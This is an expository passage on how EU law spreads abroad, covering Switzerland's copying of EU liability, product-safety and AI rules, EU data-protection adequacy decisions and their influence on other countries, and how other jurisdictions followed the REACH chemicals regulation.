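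Switzerland nearly took on a broad obligation to adopt EU law in 1992. The government had signed the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement and drafted the laws that membership would require, but voters narrowly rejected the agreement in December. The government then reintroduced many of the same bills as ordinary domestic legislation, under the name Swisslex. Jenni (2013), in *Direkte und indirekte Europäisierung der schweizerischen Bundesgesetzgebung*, counts 27 Swisslex bills that took effect between 1993 and 1995. They covered areas including technical standards, intellectual property, consumer protection and labour law. Some gained a reciprocity clause in the process, which gives foreigners the new rights only if their own country treats the Swiss the same.

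By 1999 the government described its copying of EU law as systematic. But in 2006 a less EU-friendly Federal Council said it would follow EU law only where Swiss economic interests justified it. By then a series of bilateral treaties with the EU had also taken effect, and the government preferred treaties to copying EU law.

### How Sabine Jenni counted the copies

Sabine Jenni, then a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, built a dataset to measure how much EU law had entered Swiss statutes. It covers every federal act that was in force for at least a year between 1990 and 2010. She coded each new act, total revision and partial revision, but not repeals. She based her coding on the government's explanatory reports and on parliamentary committee reports, especially their chapters on Europe.

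For each change, she asked whether a treaty with the EU required it and, separately, how its content compared with the EU law in force on that date. She used three categories for the comparison. A full alignment brought the act completely into line with EU law. A partial alignment adopted some EU provisions and left out others. The 2006 revision of the Patent Act, for example, adopted most EU provisions but kept a Swiss rule on when a patent holder loses control over the resale of goods. A compatible change adopted nothing new from EU law but kept the existing match with it.

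Just under 10% of all changes were full alignments. Partial alignments were rarer, so fewer than one change in five brought Swiss law closer to EU law. A third of all changes fell into one of the three categories, and Jenni calls these changes Europeanised. The rest of that third were compatible changes, which only stayed within the limits of EU law, so the figure is not the share of Swiss law that comes from Brussels. Compatible changes would not count as diffusion on the four-outcome scale introduced at the start, although they may mean that EU law kept parliament from doing something else.

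Treaties required only a quarter of the Europeanised changes. The rest count as voluntary and make up about a quarter of all changes to federal law, but some were less voluntary than they look. While Switzerland was negotiating a treaty on land transport, the EU pressed it to raise its weight limit for lorries from 28 to 40 tonnes. Switzerland also aligned two education laws with EU rules in the early 1990s to prepare for joining Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme. Jenni (2014), in *Europeanization of Swiss Law-Making*, counted changes linked to treaty negotiations as well as those that carried out treaties, and together these account for about half of the Europeanised changes. Changes that copied EU law but were unconnected to a treaty therefore make up roughly one in six of all changes to federal law.

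Voluntary alignments with EU law also became less complete. Two thirds were full in the 1990s, but partial ones became more common after 2000. When parliament first opened telecommunications and energy to competition, it aligned both acts with EU law, but every later alignment in public services was partial. Swisslex supplied more than a quarter of the full alignments of the 1990s, so the peak in Swiss alignment owed a lot to bills that officials had written for a treaty voters then rejected.

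Jenni (2015), in *Switzerland's Regulatory European Integration*, found that the number of federal laws transposing EU rules did not vary with party positions or with how much voters cared about Europe. Only integration measures that needed parliament's approval did. Officials seem to have done much of the copying quietly, on subjects that few voters noticed. Voters do notice AI, so the pattern may not extend to it.

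### How far to trust the figures

Jenni reports that earlier Swiss counts found a similar pattern. Ali Arbia took a random sample of laws from 1996 to 2005 and found strong EU influence in 8.1% of them and medium influence in 40%. Emilie Kohler, who studied 2004 to 2007, tied a fifth of the Europeanised reforms to a treaty, and Roy Gava and Frédéric Varone put the treaty share at a quarter. Across the counts, close copies were rare and treaties required only a minority of the changes. The share of laws showing moderate influence varies more between counts, and coders have the most room for judgment in that category.

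Studies of EU members put the Europeanised share of national legislation at just over 10% in Finland and the Netherlands, about 25% in Austria and Germany, and close to 40% in Spain. Switzerland's share, a third, falls within that range, but the comparison shows only that Switzerland is no outlier. An EU regulation applies directly in member states without a national statute, while Switzerland has to pass a law to get the same rule. The percentage also depends on how many other laws a parliament passes.

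Jenni's method leaves out ordinances, the detailed rules that the government issues under a statute, because officials do not publish their compatibility checks for them. Ordinances contain much of the technical product regulation, so the data probably understate copying in the field closest to AI safety. The method also records how well a law matched EU law only on the day it passed, and Parliament often does not update its copies when EU law changes. In 1994 it rewrote the Code of Obligations article on workers' rights in business transfers to match a 1977 directive, and nearly two decades later it had still not updated the article to match the EU's newer version.

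Officials supplied the evidence, and they have a motive to be vague about how much of a bill they took from the EU, because Europe is a sensitive subject in Switzerland. A single large reform can also distort a year's figures. One railway reform accounted for 23 of the 26 full alignments in 2009.

### The liability law that came with the package

Switzerland's Product Liability Act dates from June 1993 and took effect on 1 January 1994. It came through Swisslex and closely follows the 1985 Directive. Jenni counts it among a few social reforms that the EEA debate prompted, along with a consumer right to withdraw from certain contracts and a law on consulting employees. She argues that because Swiss voters can force a referendum on most laws, groups able to gather the signatures could demand better protection in return for opening the economy. The liability law did not make it easier for exporters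 to get goods across the border, but it came in the same package as laws that did.

Parliament has since been slow to update Swiss law to match the Directive. When the EU extended the Directive to unprocessed farm products in 1999, Switzerland took about ten years to follow. The courts have done more to keep Swiss law aligned with EU law. The Federal Supreme Court held in 2003 that, in case of doubt, judges should interpret a law adapted to EU law in line with EU law, and should also consider later developments in EU law. Judges can do this only as far as the Swiss text allows, and the court interpreted the principle narrowly in a 2011 competition case.

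A patient in Lausanne injured by the same insulin app as the woman in Lyon therefore has a weaker claim. She can sue under the Swiss Product Liability Act if a judge accepts that software is a product. Most Swiss scholars accept this, but it is not written in the Act. If an update caused the error, the company can argue that the defect arose after the sale. She also lacks the presumptions and the right to disclosure that the 2024 Directive gives the woman in Lyon.

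### Whether to follow the 2024 Directive

Isabelle Wildhaber, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, makes the case for following the EU in a chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues. Switzerland's Product Liability Act assumes a physical object that never changes after it leaves the factory, so it handles software updates and learning systems badly. The EU accounted for 56% of Swiss trade in goods in 2021, and Wildhaber thinks that matching liability rules help keep Switzerland compatible with the single market. About ten years ago, when it revised the limitation periods for claims, the government said it saw no reason to stop matching EU rules. The case for acting has become stronger since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive and Switzerland decided not to adopt the AI Act, because the Product Liability Act is now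 the main general statute through which Swiss law could address harm from AI.

Trade is the weakest argument for Switzerland adopting the EU's liability rules, since Swiss liability law does not affect whether a Swiss company may sell in the EU. A common rule would save exporters some legal fees. The argument about protecting people injured in Switzerland is stronger, and it does not depend on exports to the EU.

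A federal expert group concluded in 2019 that Swiss law, which does not single out particular technologies, could deal with AI as it stood. The case for relying on existing tort law rests mainly on Article 55 of the Code of Obligations, which makes a business liable for harm done by its employees unless it proves that it took due care. The Federal Supreme Court has made that difficult to prove. In a 1984 case, a loop cast into a concrete manhole frame of almost 700 kilograms tore while workers were lifting the frame, which crushed a man's foot. The court held the manufacturer liable for the way it had organised its work, and manufacturers have since had to run their businesses so that the risk to others is as small as possible.

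Tort law also covers cases that the Product Liability Act excludes. In 1998 a foal worth about 20,000 francs broke its neck in a feeding rack, and the horse breeder could not use the Act because the animal did not serve a private purpose. Article 55 has no such limit. It also requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and supply updates if necessary, a duty that the 2024 Directive does not impose. The courts have also made claims easier to prove. Since a case about a coffee pot, an injured person has had to show only that a product was less safe than an average consumer could expect, without identifying what was wrong with it. Wildhaber accepts that judges could build on such rulings to provide some of the Directive's help with evidence.

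Still, a defendant can avoid liability under Article 55 by showing that it took due care, and an AI developer with good procedures may be able to do so even while its system goes on injuring people. Swiss law also has no general equivalent of the Directive's presumptions, and the Federal Supreme Court refused to shift the burden of proof to the maker in a case about a hip implant. The government's own experts have since also concluded that the Product Liability Act needs changes, in both the overview and the legal analysis that the government published in February 2025.

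Wildhaber expects Switzerland to adopt the 2024 Directive eventually, perhaps with a few local changes, such as compensation for damaged property whether or not it was in private use. The government has not yet begun, and Lagger, Chammah and Schellhas (2026) report in the guide *Switzerland Law and Practice* that the responsible authority has no mandate to revise the Act.

Switzerland took almost eight years to copy the 1985 Directive and seven and a half to pass a statute based on the EU's 2001 directive on product safety. At that pace it would adopt the 2024 Directive around 2032, so its delay is weaker evidence about the final outcome than it seems. The delay still counts against a quick spread of the new rules, since few non-members have closer ties to the EU or a longer habit of copying its law.

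### Product safety: aligned again

The government has moved faster on product safety. In 2023 the EU replaced its 2001 directive with a regulation on general product safety, and in February 2025 the Federal Council announced that it would revise the Swiss Product Safety Act to adopt the regulation's main elements. The draft, which it released for public consultation in June 2026, covers online sales, market surveillance and cooperation with foreign authorities. *Switzerland Trends and Developments* (2026), by Lagger, Chammah and Schellhas, identifies the motive as easier trade and continued access to the EU market.

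| EU law | Must products meet it to enter the EU? | Swiss response |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 Directive (liability) | No | Copied in 1993, through Swisslex |
| 2001 product safety directive | Yes | Copied in 2009 |
| 2023 product safety regulation | Yes | Draft law in consultation since June 2026 |
| 2024 Directive (liability) | No | No mandate to revise the Act by mid-2026 |
| AI Act | Yes | Declined in February 2025 |

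The safety and liability revisions involved the same lawyers and exporters, but only the safety revision concerns rules that affect access to the EU market. That fits the prediction that governments copy safety rules more readily than liability rules. Five cases from one country cannot settle the question, though, and other Swiss plans fit the prediction less well. For example, the government has drafted a law on companies' human-rights and environmental duties that builds on two EU directives, neither of which controls whether goods may enter the EU. Copying EU rules also doesn't bring all the benefits of full participation. Even with matching rules, Switzerland remains outside Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, so a company recalling a product has to deal with the Swiss and EU authorities separately.

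### Why Switzerland declined the AI Act

The AI Act is the hardest case to explain, because it does set conditions for market access. On 12 February 2025, two days before it announced the product safety revision, the Federal Council decided not to copy the Act and instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has many more members. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025. It plans a minimal version that will apply mostly to public bodies, and to private companies only where fundamental rights also govern relations between private parties. It plans to make other changes through sector-specific laws, alongside voluntary industry codes.

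The Swiss government was informed about EU digital policy when it decided not to follow the AI Act. A federal working group, IK-EUDP, tracks that policy, and its *Die Schweiz und die Digitalpolitik der Europäischen Union* (February 2025) identified 33 EU measures that matter to Switzerland. The decision was partly due to the work involved, as the legal analysis published by BAKOM, the Federal Office of Communications, found that moving towards the AI Act would take extensive legislation. Business was also against it. The employers' and industry federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision, and its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) rejects any AI-specific law, above all one on the EU's model.

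The choice leaves gaps. *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Wenger Vieli, notes that the EU bans AI systems that read emotions at work and in schools, but that it is unclear what will happen to them in Switzerland. It also finds that existing Swiss law has few tools against the kind of systemic risks that the AI Act's duties for the largest models address.

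The Federal Council had asked for a draft law ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, but it has not appeared. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that the government set the consultation for spring 2027 when it released an interim update on 28 October. The update consisted of a survey of measures in each sector and a toolkit for writing voluntary codes. Binding rules are still some way off because the consultation comes before a bill reaches parliament.

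Pressure for stronger AI rules, mostly international ones, has grown in the meantime because Switzerland will host a global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, favours only "minimal" international governance of AI (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). In October, members of parliament from every parliamentary group called for the summit to focus on global risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The government has since rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shares some of the motion's aims (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

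Another treaty may revive the market-access argument for adopting the AI Act. Under the mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU, each side accepts the other's safety assessments for products such as machinery and medical devices. Wenger Vieli calculates that the AI Act will cover products containing AI in more than half of the agreement's product categories. If the EU does not regard Swiss rules as equivalent, Swiss manufacturers could lose this recognition for those products. Switzerland therefore has more reason than most countries to reconsider declining the Act, although declining it does Swiss exporters little harm until the duties for AI inside products apply in August 2028.

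## Data protection: how EU privacy law spread, and where it did not

Just as the mutual recognition agreement gives Switzerland a reason to match EU product rules, the adequacy decision gives every country outside the EU a reason to match EU data protection law. Privacy law is therefore a good test of whether governments copy EU law when they are rewarded for it.

### A gate for data, with a side door

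Suppose the maker of the insulin app has a French subsidiary that sends users' glucose readings to a support team abroad. Two EU laws have governed such transfers: the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which took effect in 1998, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018. Under both, the subsidiary needs no special paperwork if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision for the destination, as it has for Uruguay. For a country without one, such as Colombia, the subsidiary usually needs each user's consent, a standard contract drafted by the Commission, or a regulator's approval of privacy rules for the whole corporate group. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club*, point out that companies must redraft the contracts whenever their processing changes, and that the fixed costs burden small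 firms most.

Adequacy is thus a market-access gate, a rule that a product or data flow must meet before it may cross the EU's border. Companies in countries without adequacy can still transfer data by paying for contracts. A government that obtains adequacy removes that cost for all its companies at once. Those companies can also exchange Europeans' data with companies in other approved countries, a group economists call the adequacy club.

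Besides the privacy statute, the Commission examines the rule of law, the regulator's independence and how easily state agencies can get at the data. It also decides which governments to negotiate with, and its published criteria for choosing them include the overall political relationship. Between 2000 and 2023 it granted adequacy 17 times. Three decisions covered successive arrangements with the United States, and five went to very small territories such as Jersey and Andorra. The other nine went to Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Uruguay.

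*EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, concludes that trade considerations led the Commission to approve some countries whose data protection fell short of the EU's own standard. It finds that the Commission now has stricter criteria but applies them inconsistently. *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), by ITIF, an American think tank hostile to the adequacy system, gives examples. The Commission approved Argentina although European privacy regulators had raised concerns about its law. The regulators dismissed a gap in New Zealand's rules because the country was far away and its economy too small for the gap to matter much.

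### What the counts measure

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has counted national privacy laws for more than a decade. Sweden passed the first in 1973, and his *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* lists 172 countries with one by March 2025. On average, 3.3 countries a year have adopted their first privacy law since 1973, but the average since 2020 is 5.4. His latest survey, *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first-time adoptions.

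The total depends on what counts as a privacy law. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives a lower figure of 144. Greenleaf and the IAPP both give 120 for 2017, so the number of countries has grown since then by either 52 or 24.

Neither total measures EU influence. To measure it, Greenleaf looks for "European elements", features that European instruments introduced or developed in a distinctive form. They include an independent regulator, extra safeguards for sensitive data and limits on exporting data to countries with weak protection. A coder reads each law and records which elements it contains. Greenleaf used this method in 2012 and found that 32 of 39 non-European laws closely resembled the 1995 Directive, according to *The European model* (Saliou,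 2021), an article for the research lab of France's privacy regulator. By 2012, 81 countries had a general privacy law and the GDPR was still a proposal, so it cannot have started the spread, though it may have sped it up.

The GDPR's new features spread less widely. By 2021, only seven Asian countries had adopted or were considering a right to data portability, which lets people take their data to a competing service. Only three had adopted or were considering a requirement that foreign companies appoint a local representative.

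The coding shows only that a law resembles EU law, not that the country copied it from the EU. Some of the elements go back to Convention 108, a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, and a country could have taken them from there. But a country may join the treaty to help win EU approval, because under the GDPR's preamble the Commission should take membership into account. A government may also copy a neighbour's law that was itself copied from the EU's.

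McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the wording of data protection laws. (Christopher Crum of the Oxford Internet Institute is not the Ben Crum who applied experimentalist theory to AI.) One of their measures, Jaccard distance, is the share of short text strings in two laws that appear in only one of them. If two laws contain 100 different strings between them and share 25, the distance is 0.75. To help interpret these distances, the study also measured pairs of laws whose relationship historians already know.

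| Pair of laws | Known relationship | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Copied | 0.54 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | The question | 0.75 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Influenced | 0.77 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.93 |

On the scale of outcomes set out at the start, most privacy laws therefore look more like copied principle than copied text. Close matches make up 14% of pairs by Jaccard distance, but only 1.4% by cosine distance.

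McNicholas and Crum also found that countries' laws resembled those of their regional neighbours more than they kept converging on the EU's text. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados, for example, both let companies process personal data when necessary to administer justice, which the GDPR does not list as a separate ground. Zimbabwe accepts implied consent, which the GDPR does not.

They infer from the timing that legislators were mostly emulating other countries rather than learning from their results. In the four most similar pairs of privacy laws, the second law followed the first by an average of 3.5 years, compared with 28 years or more for bills of rights. A legislature that copies so quickly has seen few of the first law's effects. But four pairs are little evidence, and 3.5 years is long enough to notice whether a law has driven businesses away.

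### Is the reward large enough to explain the copying?

The closest statistical test of whether trade with the EU leads countries to copy its laws concerns competition law. Bradford, Chilton and Linos (2022) applied the gravity model from trade economics, in which two countries trade more when their economies are larger and closer together. Using data on antitrust laws from 1958 to 2010, they showed that legal diffusion follows the same pattern. In related work, Bradford and colleagues found that larger economies, and those closer to the EU, kept their antitrust laws more in line with the EU's.

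The EU has no adequacy decisions for competition law, yet size and proximity still predict which countries follow its rules. The same pattern in privacy law would therefore not show that adequacy decisions caused it, because the pattern could just as well come from closer contact between officials, lawyers and companies.

Economists have measured the trade reward for adequacy more directly. Ferracane and colleagues compared trade between the same pairs of countries before and after an adequacy decision, controlling for anything that changed in either country as a whole in a given year. Their first estimate, in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (2023), associated adequacy with a 6 to 14% rise in digital trade, mostly because of arrangements with the United States. The published version, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues' *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy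 club* (2026), estimates a rise of 7 to 9% relative to trade in other sectors.

How much of this gain depends on the United States varies with the method. When Ferracane and colleagues looked only at total digital trade with the EU, the American frameworks raised it by about 8% and the other decisions had no detectable effect. When they compared growth in digital and other sectors within the same pair of countries, the other decisions raised digital trade by some 7 to 9%, and the evidence for an effect of the American frameworks was weaker. Under both methods, trade between approved countries rose only when the United States was one of them, which makes sense if companies in Argentina or Israel rely on American cloud and software suppliers.

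For some countries the gain was larger. *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adequacy raised exports of digitally deliverable services to other approved countries by about 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, and that the effect can take five years or more to build up. These two countries are the clearest cases of governments reforming their laws to gain adequacy. Both wanted the trade benefit as well as the protection for their citizens, and their example then helped other Latin American governments develop data protection standards.

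Most governments that passed EU-style privacy laws never received an adequacy decision from the EU. Because there are so many of them, Ferracane and colleagues doubt that adopting a GDPR-like law much improves a country's chances. A government that understood this would not have passed a privacy law for the sake of adequacy alone. Governments may have hoped for it anyway, but they had other influences too. The EU's 2008 trade agreement with a group of Caribbean states obliged them to set up data protection frameworks, which may partly explain why Caribbean laws look alike. An association of French-speaking privacy regulators helped Madagascar revise its draft law. Tunisia modelled its statute on France's but exempted public bodies from duties that apply to private ones.

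### Japan, Singapore and the case for local politics

Japan is the usual example of a country that changed its law to win EU approval for data transfers. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, describes the process as bilateral negotiation rather than the EU dictating terms. In his account, the threat of blocked data gave the EU leverage, but it accepted different routes to approval. He also argues that EU law spread partly because one general statute for both business and government is easier to copy than the American mixture of sector-specific laws. The EU had chosen that form to harmonise its members' rules.

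Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, adapted Greenleaf's method to follow Japan and Singapore over three decades. She listed 28 features of EU law and recorded when each first appeared in the two countries' rules. Japan had adopted three by 2005, another twelve by 2016 and two more by 2022. Singapore adopted four in a voluntary code of 2002, three in its 2012 statute and two in later amendments.

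The scores are rough. They count only new features, so a country whose early rules overlapped with the EU's gains few points later. Zhang's table also lists data portability as part of Singapore's last reform, while her text lists a rule on anonymised data instead. Still, some coding errors would not close a gap of 17 to 9, and Japan's major reform passed in 2015, before the GDPR.

Zhang attributes Japan's convergence mainly to socialisation, in which officials absorb foreign norms through long contact. Masao Horibe, for example, sat on the expert group that drafted the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He later helped write Japan's law and chaired its privacy regulator. But Zhang also notes that Japan's 2015 reform set up an independent regulator and restricted data exports partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria. Trade negotiations with the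 EU had begun in 2013, and the EU granted Japan adequacy in 2019. Long contact may explain why Japanese officials found the EU model acceptable, but the adequacy criteria better explain why they adopted those two features when they did.

Zhang finds that competition mattered most in Singapore, above all with Hong Kong, which had passed a privacy ordinance in 1996. The EU's rule on data transfers was also a concern. In 2002 a government advisory committee warned that Singapore's existing e-commerce code had ignored the rule and that this could put local businesses at a disadvantage. But the government responded with a voluntary code and, ten years later, a statute designed to keep the city attractive to business. Singapore has not obtained an adequacy decision from the EU.

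Corning (2024), in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, argues that the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia needed privacy rules mainly because daily life and commerce were moving online, a cause that accounts centred on Brussels miss. The GDPR then served as a template. This argument explains why these countries legislated better than it explains the form their laws took, since a government with purely domestic concerns had no obvious reason to restrict exports of data to countries with weaker laws.

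The domestic-demand and gate explanations also lead to different predictions. If the gate matters most, copying should slow as Asian countries trade more with one another and relatively less with Europe, which Clarisse Girot, a specialist in Asian privacy law, said she expected when Saliou interviewed her in 2021. If Corning is right, Asian governments will keep legislating but borrow from whichever model suits them.

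### The United States: an exception for companies that volunteer

Cullen International (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions in June and found that only the United States lacked a comprehensive national privacy law. The country has still had access to the EU's adequacy system for most of the past 25 years, through frameworks that approve individual companies rather than American law as a whole.

The first EU-US data transfer framework, Safe Harbor, dates from 2000. A company under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could receive data from the EU if it promised to follow seven privacy principles. More than 4,500 companies did. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the framework down after a complaint by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, because it did too little to limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. Negotiators replaced it within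 a year with Privacy Shield, which added assurances from the US government and a way for Europeans to complain. Some 5,300 companies had joined by the time the court struck it down in 2020. The third version, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in 2023, and 2,675 companies had signed up by early 2025.

The EU's limits on data transfers therefore changed US practice a little. Washington made new promises about surveillance each time the EU's top court struck down a transfer framework, and thousands of companies accepted EU-style duties that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce. Companies also spent billions of dollars on the GDPR itself, according to Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary. But Congress did not pass a general privacy law, although that would have given the frameworks a firmer basis.

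A commercial guide, *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*, lists 24 American states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, 20 of them in force by July 2026. California passed the first in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect. Most later states followed a milder model that Virginia adopted in 2021. Virginia's law uses the EU's terms "controller" and "processor" and requires risk assessments for some uses of data. But companies can process most data by default, consumers can opt out of only certain uses, and only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

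The prospect of EU approval for data transfers can hardly explain the spread of privacy laws among American states. The GDPR allows the Commission to approve a single territory within a country, but no American state has obtained such a decision, and a state that copies Virginia's law is not seeking one. States mostly copied each other, though some of the vocabulary and a few legal devices in their laws go back to Europe. If AI law followed a similar pattern, European ideas would enter state statutes in weaker form, and only after one influential state had adopted them.

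### China and Britain

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles the GDPR more closely than any American law does. According to Zhang's summary, Rogier Creemers found that Chinese legislators drew heavily on the GDPR's consumer protections but rejected its premise that privacy is a fundamental right. The law does not stop the state from accessing personal data. ITIF cites a report prepared for the EU's privacy regulators that found no meaningful protection against government access in China, India or Russia.

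Because of that gap, China could not expect an adequacy decision, so the prospect of one cannot explain why it borrowed so much from the GDPR. Its legislators seem to have used the GDPR as a blueprint for regulating companies and left out the parts that would have restrained the government. They also copied its restrictions on sending data abroad. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* reports that China has now completed its rules for the three routes by which companies may send personal data abroad. Other countries restrict transfers too, and ITIF counts 73 that keep some kind of list of approved destinations.

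Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and in 2021 the Commission granted it adequacy, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU. Parliament then loosened the inherited text with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives companies more freedom to automate decisions and relaxes the test for sending data abroad. The changes were modest, and the Commission renewed its adequacy decision in December 2025. The government wanted to cut regulation, but it had a reason to stop well short of changes that would have ended its companies' free access to EU data. The Commission has meanwhile proposed changes to the GDPR itself, which IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* describes as significant reforms, so countries that copied the 2016 text may soon have laws based on an outdated version.

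### Why the largest host got different terms

Japan rewrote its privacy statute to obtain an EU adequacy decision, while the United States obtained one without a comparable statute. The trade estimates suggest why the EU accepted this. Adequacy decisions raised trade among the EU and its approved partners only when American companies could take part, so a long exclusion of the United States would have hurt European firms and those partners as well as American firms. A country has this kind of bargaining power when others cannot easily replace its services.

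The EU depends on American developers for most of the frontier AI models its companies use, so the United States would probably have the same advantage in a dispute over AI rules. Washington would be much more likely to offer commitments by individual companies than a federal statute modeled on the EU's. Smaller countries have less reason to copy the AI Act than Argentina or Japan had to copy privacy law, because copying it cannot win them an adequacy decision. The closest precedent in data protection for the 2024 Directive is China, which borrowed what was useful to it with no prospect of a reward.

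## Chemicals: which countries followed the REACH regulation

The EU's main chemicals law is Regulation 1907/2006, known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). It has no equivalent of the adequacy decisions in EU privacy law, so even if a country copies REACH word for word, its exporters still have to meet the EU's requirements in full. REACH places its conditions for entering the EU market on companies, as the AI Act does, which makes it a closer precedent for the AI Act than privacy law is.

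### No data, no market

Before REACH, chemicals laws focused on new substances. Most chemicals in use were already on sale when those laws passed, and it was up to governments to find out whether these were dangerous. REACH, which the EU adopted in December 2006, made companies supply safety data for both old and new substances.

Under REACH, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before it can be sold, a principle often shortened to "no data, no market". Suppose a South Korean company sells 50 tonnes of a solvent a year to paint makers in France. Because the company is outside the EU, it cannot register the solvent itself, so its French importer or a representative it appoints in the EU does so. The registrant must share data with other firms that register the same solvent, which saves money and reduces animal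 testing. Together they submit a dossier on the solvent's hazards and uses, and larger tonnages require more tests. From ten tonnes a year, the registrant must also assess the risks and show how users can control them.

The agency and national authorities can then check the dossier and demand more tests. If the solvent turns out to cause cancer, the Commission may put it on a list of substances that nobody may use after a set date without authorisation. An applicant normally has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The EU can also restrict or ban a substance outright, but to do so the authorities still have to demonstrate the risk. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the chemicals already on the market.

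### The campaign to stop it

American chemical companies fought the proposal from the start, with their government's help. The fullest account is *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform. These were Democratic staff working for Representative Henry Waxman, an opponent of the Bush administration, but they quote officials' emails and cables, which an environmental non-profit had obtained.

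In March 2002 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, instructed 36 American diplomatic posts outside the EU to object to the plan. His cable warned that $8.8 billion worth of products were at risk of bans or severe restrictions. That figure came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, which assumed the EU might ban imports of computers and other goods. A year later a senior American trade official "tasked" industry with supplying arguments. Companies and trade associations supplied eleven, all of which appeared in Powell's next cable, sent to posts in EU countries. Officials and lobbyists also divided up the member states. A representative of the chipmaker Intel coordinated comments for Ireland, and the group hoped Nokia and Ericsson would help to "neutralize" the environmental arguments of the Finns and Swedes.

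The US campaign had some success. The proposal that the Commission published in October 2003 exempted polymers from registration and relaxed the rules on substances in finished goods, as the US government had asked. The American Chemistry Council told its members that its efforts had brought "significant concessions". But it had an interest in claiming credit, and European manufacturers were lobbying for changes too, so nobody can tell how much the Americans achieved on their own. Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, a doctoral dissertation by a former chemical-company lawyer, reports that Europeans widely thought the campaign had backfired, and suggests that it may have made their leaders more determined.

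The United States also took its complaints to the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade, where Canada, Japan, China, Brazil and others supported it. Chile worried about its copper exports. The EU replied by letting foreign governments and companies comment on the draft online. From 2004 the other governments mostly argued about details rather than the EU's right to regulate. The United States never opened a formal dispute or proposed a detailed alternative. REACH was therefore the most complete model available when other governments reformed their own chemicals laws, though foreign companies had already helped to trim it.

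### Who made companies register old chemicals

REACH's main innovation was the duty to register substances already on sale. Foreign laws, including some nicknamed "REACH", differ most on that point.

| Jurisdiction | Reform | Duty for chemicals already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2017 regulation | Register with safety data, as in the EU |
| South Korea | 2013 act | Register from one tonne a year |
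| Britain | Own system since 2021 | Register, with later deadlines than the EU's |
| Taiwan | Registration rules, 2019 | Register |
| Japan | 2009 amendment | Report volumes each year, and supply hazard data if the government asks |
| United States | 2016 amendment | No registration, but the regulator can order tests |
| China | 2010 rules | Almost none, since the rules concern new substances |
| Switzerland | 2004 alignment, before REACH | No registration |

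Apart from Britain's, Turkey's copy of REACH is the closest, including even the forums in which companies share data and the limits on animal testing. *Ripples of REACH* (Tracy and Denison, 2011), a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, describes an earlier Turkish rule from 2008 that set up an inventory of chemicals with REACH's threshold of one tonne. Turkey has a customs union with the EU and was a candidate for membership, so it had reasons to follow EU product law that few other countries share. The Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of former Soviet republics led by Russia, also adopted a registration system on the European model in 2017. It had planned to apply the system from 2023, but Pasquier judged that date doubtful after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

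South Korea's reasons were more mixed. Katja Biedenkopf, a political scientist who studied its law in 2013, found REACH's concepts and wording throughout. Pasquier summarises her explanation as a combination of domestic politics, dependence on exports and learning from European policy. The country had begun tightening its environmental rules before REACH. Lee's *Policy convergence between Korea and the European Union* (2015) adds worries about competitiveness and a series of domestic accidents involving chemicals. The accidents were separate from market pull and help to explain why parliament acted when it did, with REACH as the obvious text to work from.

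Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, tested such explanations by ranking governments on how far they had harmonised their rules with REACH and estimating which conditions made a higher rank more likely. Competition for export markets and communication between countries both did, while intergovernmental institutions made no detectable difference. This is good evidence for the trade explanation, but countries that trade a lot also tend to communicate a lot, so the two influences are hard to separate.

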